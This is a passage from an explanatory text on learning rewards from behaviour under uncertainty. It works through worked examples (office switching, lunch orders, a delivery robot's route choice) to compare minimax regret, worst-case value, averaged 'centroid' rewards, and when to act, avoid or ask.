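| It counts at least 90% of recorded recoveries as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Its goal may be unrelated to recovery | −1 | −1 |

The last two rows again involve unknown rewards. If the AI's goal could be anything, we can't predict from its behaviour in the old environment which treatment it will choose in the new one. The theorem also requires data on the effects of every decision, so records of an AI that had only given treatment B would not be enough.

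Bellot and colleagues show that no amount of observed behaviour can settle some questions about an AI's world model. One is whether the AI believes a patient would have done equally well if he had belonged to another social group. Every possible record of its behaviour is consistent both with the belief that group makes no difference and with the belief that it makes a large difference. So we can't learn from behaviour alone whether an AI considers its own decisions fair in this sense.

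### Choosing for someone whose reward is unknown

A robot acting for Mara may have to decide before anyone knows exactly what she wants. Suppose she is in office 1, and her choices under earlier fees have shown that *r*₂ − *r*₁ is between 0.5 and 1. The fee for switching is now 6 points, and the robot has to decide whether to switch for her. Switching would gain her 9(*r*₂ − *r*₁) − 6 points.

| | If the difference is 0.5 | If it is 0.75 | If it is 1 |
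|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from switching | −1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Regret if the robot switches | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret if the robot stays | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |

*Regret* is how far a choice falls short of the best one available. Under *minimax regret*, the robot makes the choice with the smallest worst-case regret. Here that is switching, which has a regret of at most 1.5 points, compared with 3 for staying. If the robot may choose at random, it can do better by switching with probability ⅔, which keeps its expected regret to at most 1 point whichever end of the range is true.

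Another rule selects the choice with the highest *worst-case value*, so it compares Mara's lowest possible totals. This rule has a problem when the rewards come from behaviour. Adding the same amount to both offices' rewards changes none of her choices, so an analyst can set either reward to zero, and the result depends on which one it is:

| Reward set to zero | Lowest total if she stays | Lowest total if she switches | Choice |
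|---|---|---|---|
| Office 1 | 0 | −1.5 | Stay |
| Office 2 | −10 | −7 | Switch |

Regret avoids this problem because it compares two choices under the same reward, so the added amount cancels. But minimax regret depends heavily on the extremes of the range. If the range were 0 to 1 instead, switching could lose 6 points and the robot would stay, even if a difference near 0 were very unlikely.

Averaging uses the whole range, but it requires a prior. The two Bayesian analysts who disagreed about Mara's offices now expect differences of 0.73 and 0.75, and gains from switching of 0.6 and 0.75 points, so both would switch. At a fee of 6.7 they would disagree, and the decision would depend on the choice of prior.

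### A reward that can't be hers

Most methods for learning rewards pick one member of the feasible set and plan with it. In their work on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli show that the best reward to plan with may lie outside the set. Their example has three actions. Suppose these are three lunches a robot can order for Mara, who wants either soup or salad, and the robot doesn't know which.

| Lunch | Reward if she wants soup | Reward if she wants salad |
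|---|---|---|
| Soup | 1 | 0 |
| Salad | 0 | 1 |
| Sandwich | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the robot plans with either of Mara's two possible rewards, it orders soup or salad and may lose her a full point. Ordering the sandwich loses her half a point either way. But the sandwich is not the single best lunch under either reward or any mixture of the two, and an even mixture makes all three lunches equally good. To get the robot to order the sandwich, its developer has to give it a reward that can't be Mara's.

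This is a reason to separate using a reward to describe Mara from using one to direct a robot, two tasks that the literature often combines. The reward has to come from the feasible set only for the first task.

Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more data if even the smallest worst-case loss the robot can guarantee is too large. In a simulation, they used six pieces of feedback to estimate how strongly a person preferred one driving policy to another. The feasible values ran from −0.62 to 1.02. Because this range includes zero, the feedback didn't determine which policy the person preferred. The midpoint, 0.2, could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary value in the range could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true value was 0.39.

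### Planning with an average reward

Lazzati and Metelli argue for averaging in their other paper, on generalising behaviour. They think worst-case methods may be too cautious and are often hard to compute, while methods that pick an arbitrary feasible reward are too optimistic.

Minimising average regret is the same as planning with the average reward function. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over many reward functions is its value under their average. The robot therefore needs only the mean, or *centroid*, of the feasible set.

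Weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally introduces bias, so Lazzati and Metelli limit the values and advantages that a reward can produce, and weight every reward within those limits equally. This weighting treats all the policies they consider equally in the original environment, though not necessarily in a new one. It also leads to simple formulas, which the table gives after rescaling, where *π* is the probability of an action.

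| Behavioural model | Centroid | Washing up | Leaving the dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimisation, Mara always washes up | 1 for the demonstrated action, 0 for the others | 1 | 0 |
| Entropy-regularised, she washes up 80% of the time | log *π* | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Boltzmann rationality, she washes up 80% of the time | log *π* minus its highest value in that state | 0 | −1.39 |

The second formula is the estimate that Rawat and Rust call trivial. It appears here because positive and negative potentials get equal weight, so the potential shaping averages to zero.

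The centroid also takes little data to estimate, because it depends only on what the demonstrator did and not on where other actions would have led. Suppose she optimises exactly and can reach ten states, the rarest of which appears in 1% of demonstrations. About 530 demonstrations then give a 95% chance of finding the centroid exactly.

However, the centroid rewards actions for resembling the demonstrator's, whatever they lead to. Suppose Mara's flatmate messes up the kitchen every night. If Mara washes up only to have a tidy kitchen, she no longer has a reason to do it, but a robot with any of these centroids would carry on washing up. Lazzati and Metelli saw similar behaviour in a simulated grid where they reversed the effect of the arrow keys. The learner tried to repeat the demonstrator's key presses, although these now moved it the opposite way. Averaging is therefore a reasonable default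 when a new environment resembles the old one, but a poor way to find out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

### Taking an unresolved action, avoiding it or asking

A robot faces a similar choice when it doesn't know whether an action is forbidden. Suppose a landslide closes the courier's usual route, and a delivery robot could use another route that she has never taken. In the earlier calculation, the chance that this route is forbidden was 22% after two of her trips.

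Let *b* be the benefit of the delivery if the route is permitted, and *h* the net harm of using the route if it is forbidden. Not delivering counts as zero. On average, using the route brings 0.78*b* − 0.22*h*, which is positive only if *h* is less than about 3.5 times *b*. For any probability *q* that an action is forbidden, taking it pays if

*h*/*b* < (1 − *q*)/*q*.

At a 10% chance of harm, the harm can be up to 9 times the benefit. At 50% it can be at most equal to the benefit, and at 99% at most about a hundredth of it.

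The robot could also ask the courier. If asking costs *k* and she gives a reliable answer, the robot uses the route only if it is permitted, which brings 0.78*b* − *k* on average. Asking is better than using the route without permission if *k* is below 0.22*h*, and better than staying put if *k* is below 0.78*b*. With a benefit of 10 points and a cost of 2 for asking, the average results are:

| Harm if the route is forbidden | Take it | Avoid it | Ask first | Best choice |
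|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 | 0 | 5.8 | Take it |
| 20 | 3.4 | 0 | 5.8 | Ask |
| 100 | −14.2 | 0 | 5.8 | Ask |

If the courier is hard to reach and asking loses the robot 9 points, asking is no longer worthwhile for a single delivery. The robot should then take the route when the harm is 5 or 20 and avoid it when the harm is 100. But one answer can serve many deliveries, so even with a harm of 100, asking is worthwhile if the robot expects to need the route at least twice. The net gain over two deliveries is 2 × 7.8 − 9 = 6.6 points.

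An analyst who doesn't trust the assumptions behind the figure of 22% might say only that the chance is between 10% and 50%. If the robot can't ask, it should use the route whenever the harm is smaller than the benefit, and avoid it whenever the harm is more than 9 times as large as the benefit. Between those two points, the decision depends on the exact probability. Without any probability estimate, a robot that follows minimax regret uses the route if the harm is smaller than the benefit, as it would if the chance were 50%.

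These calculations treat breaking a rule as a finite harm, because if the harm were infinite, even a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a rule would forbid an action. The robot could then never do anything it hadn't seen, since we can't certify any undemonstrated action as safe without further assumptions. Some people will still reject treating the harm as finite, since a constraint is supposed to hold whatever the reward.

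Caution also has a drawback when the stakes are low. Suppose the harm is only 1 point, perhaps because the worst outcome is an annoyed neighbour. A robot that avoids every unresolved route prevents 0.22 points of expected harm per delivery but gives up 7.8 points of expected benefit.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. If the parcel contains insulin, a missed delivery could injure someone, and *b* has to include the injury that a delivery would prevent. The cars that waited before the intersection because they couldn't find a certified policy lost only time, but a car that stopped on a motorway for the same reason could cause a crash.
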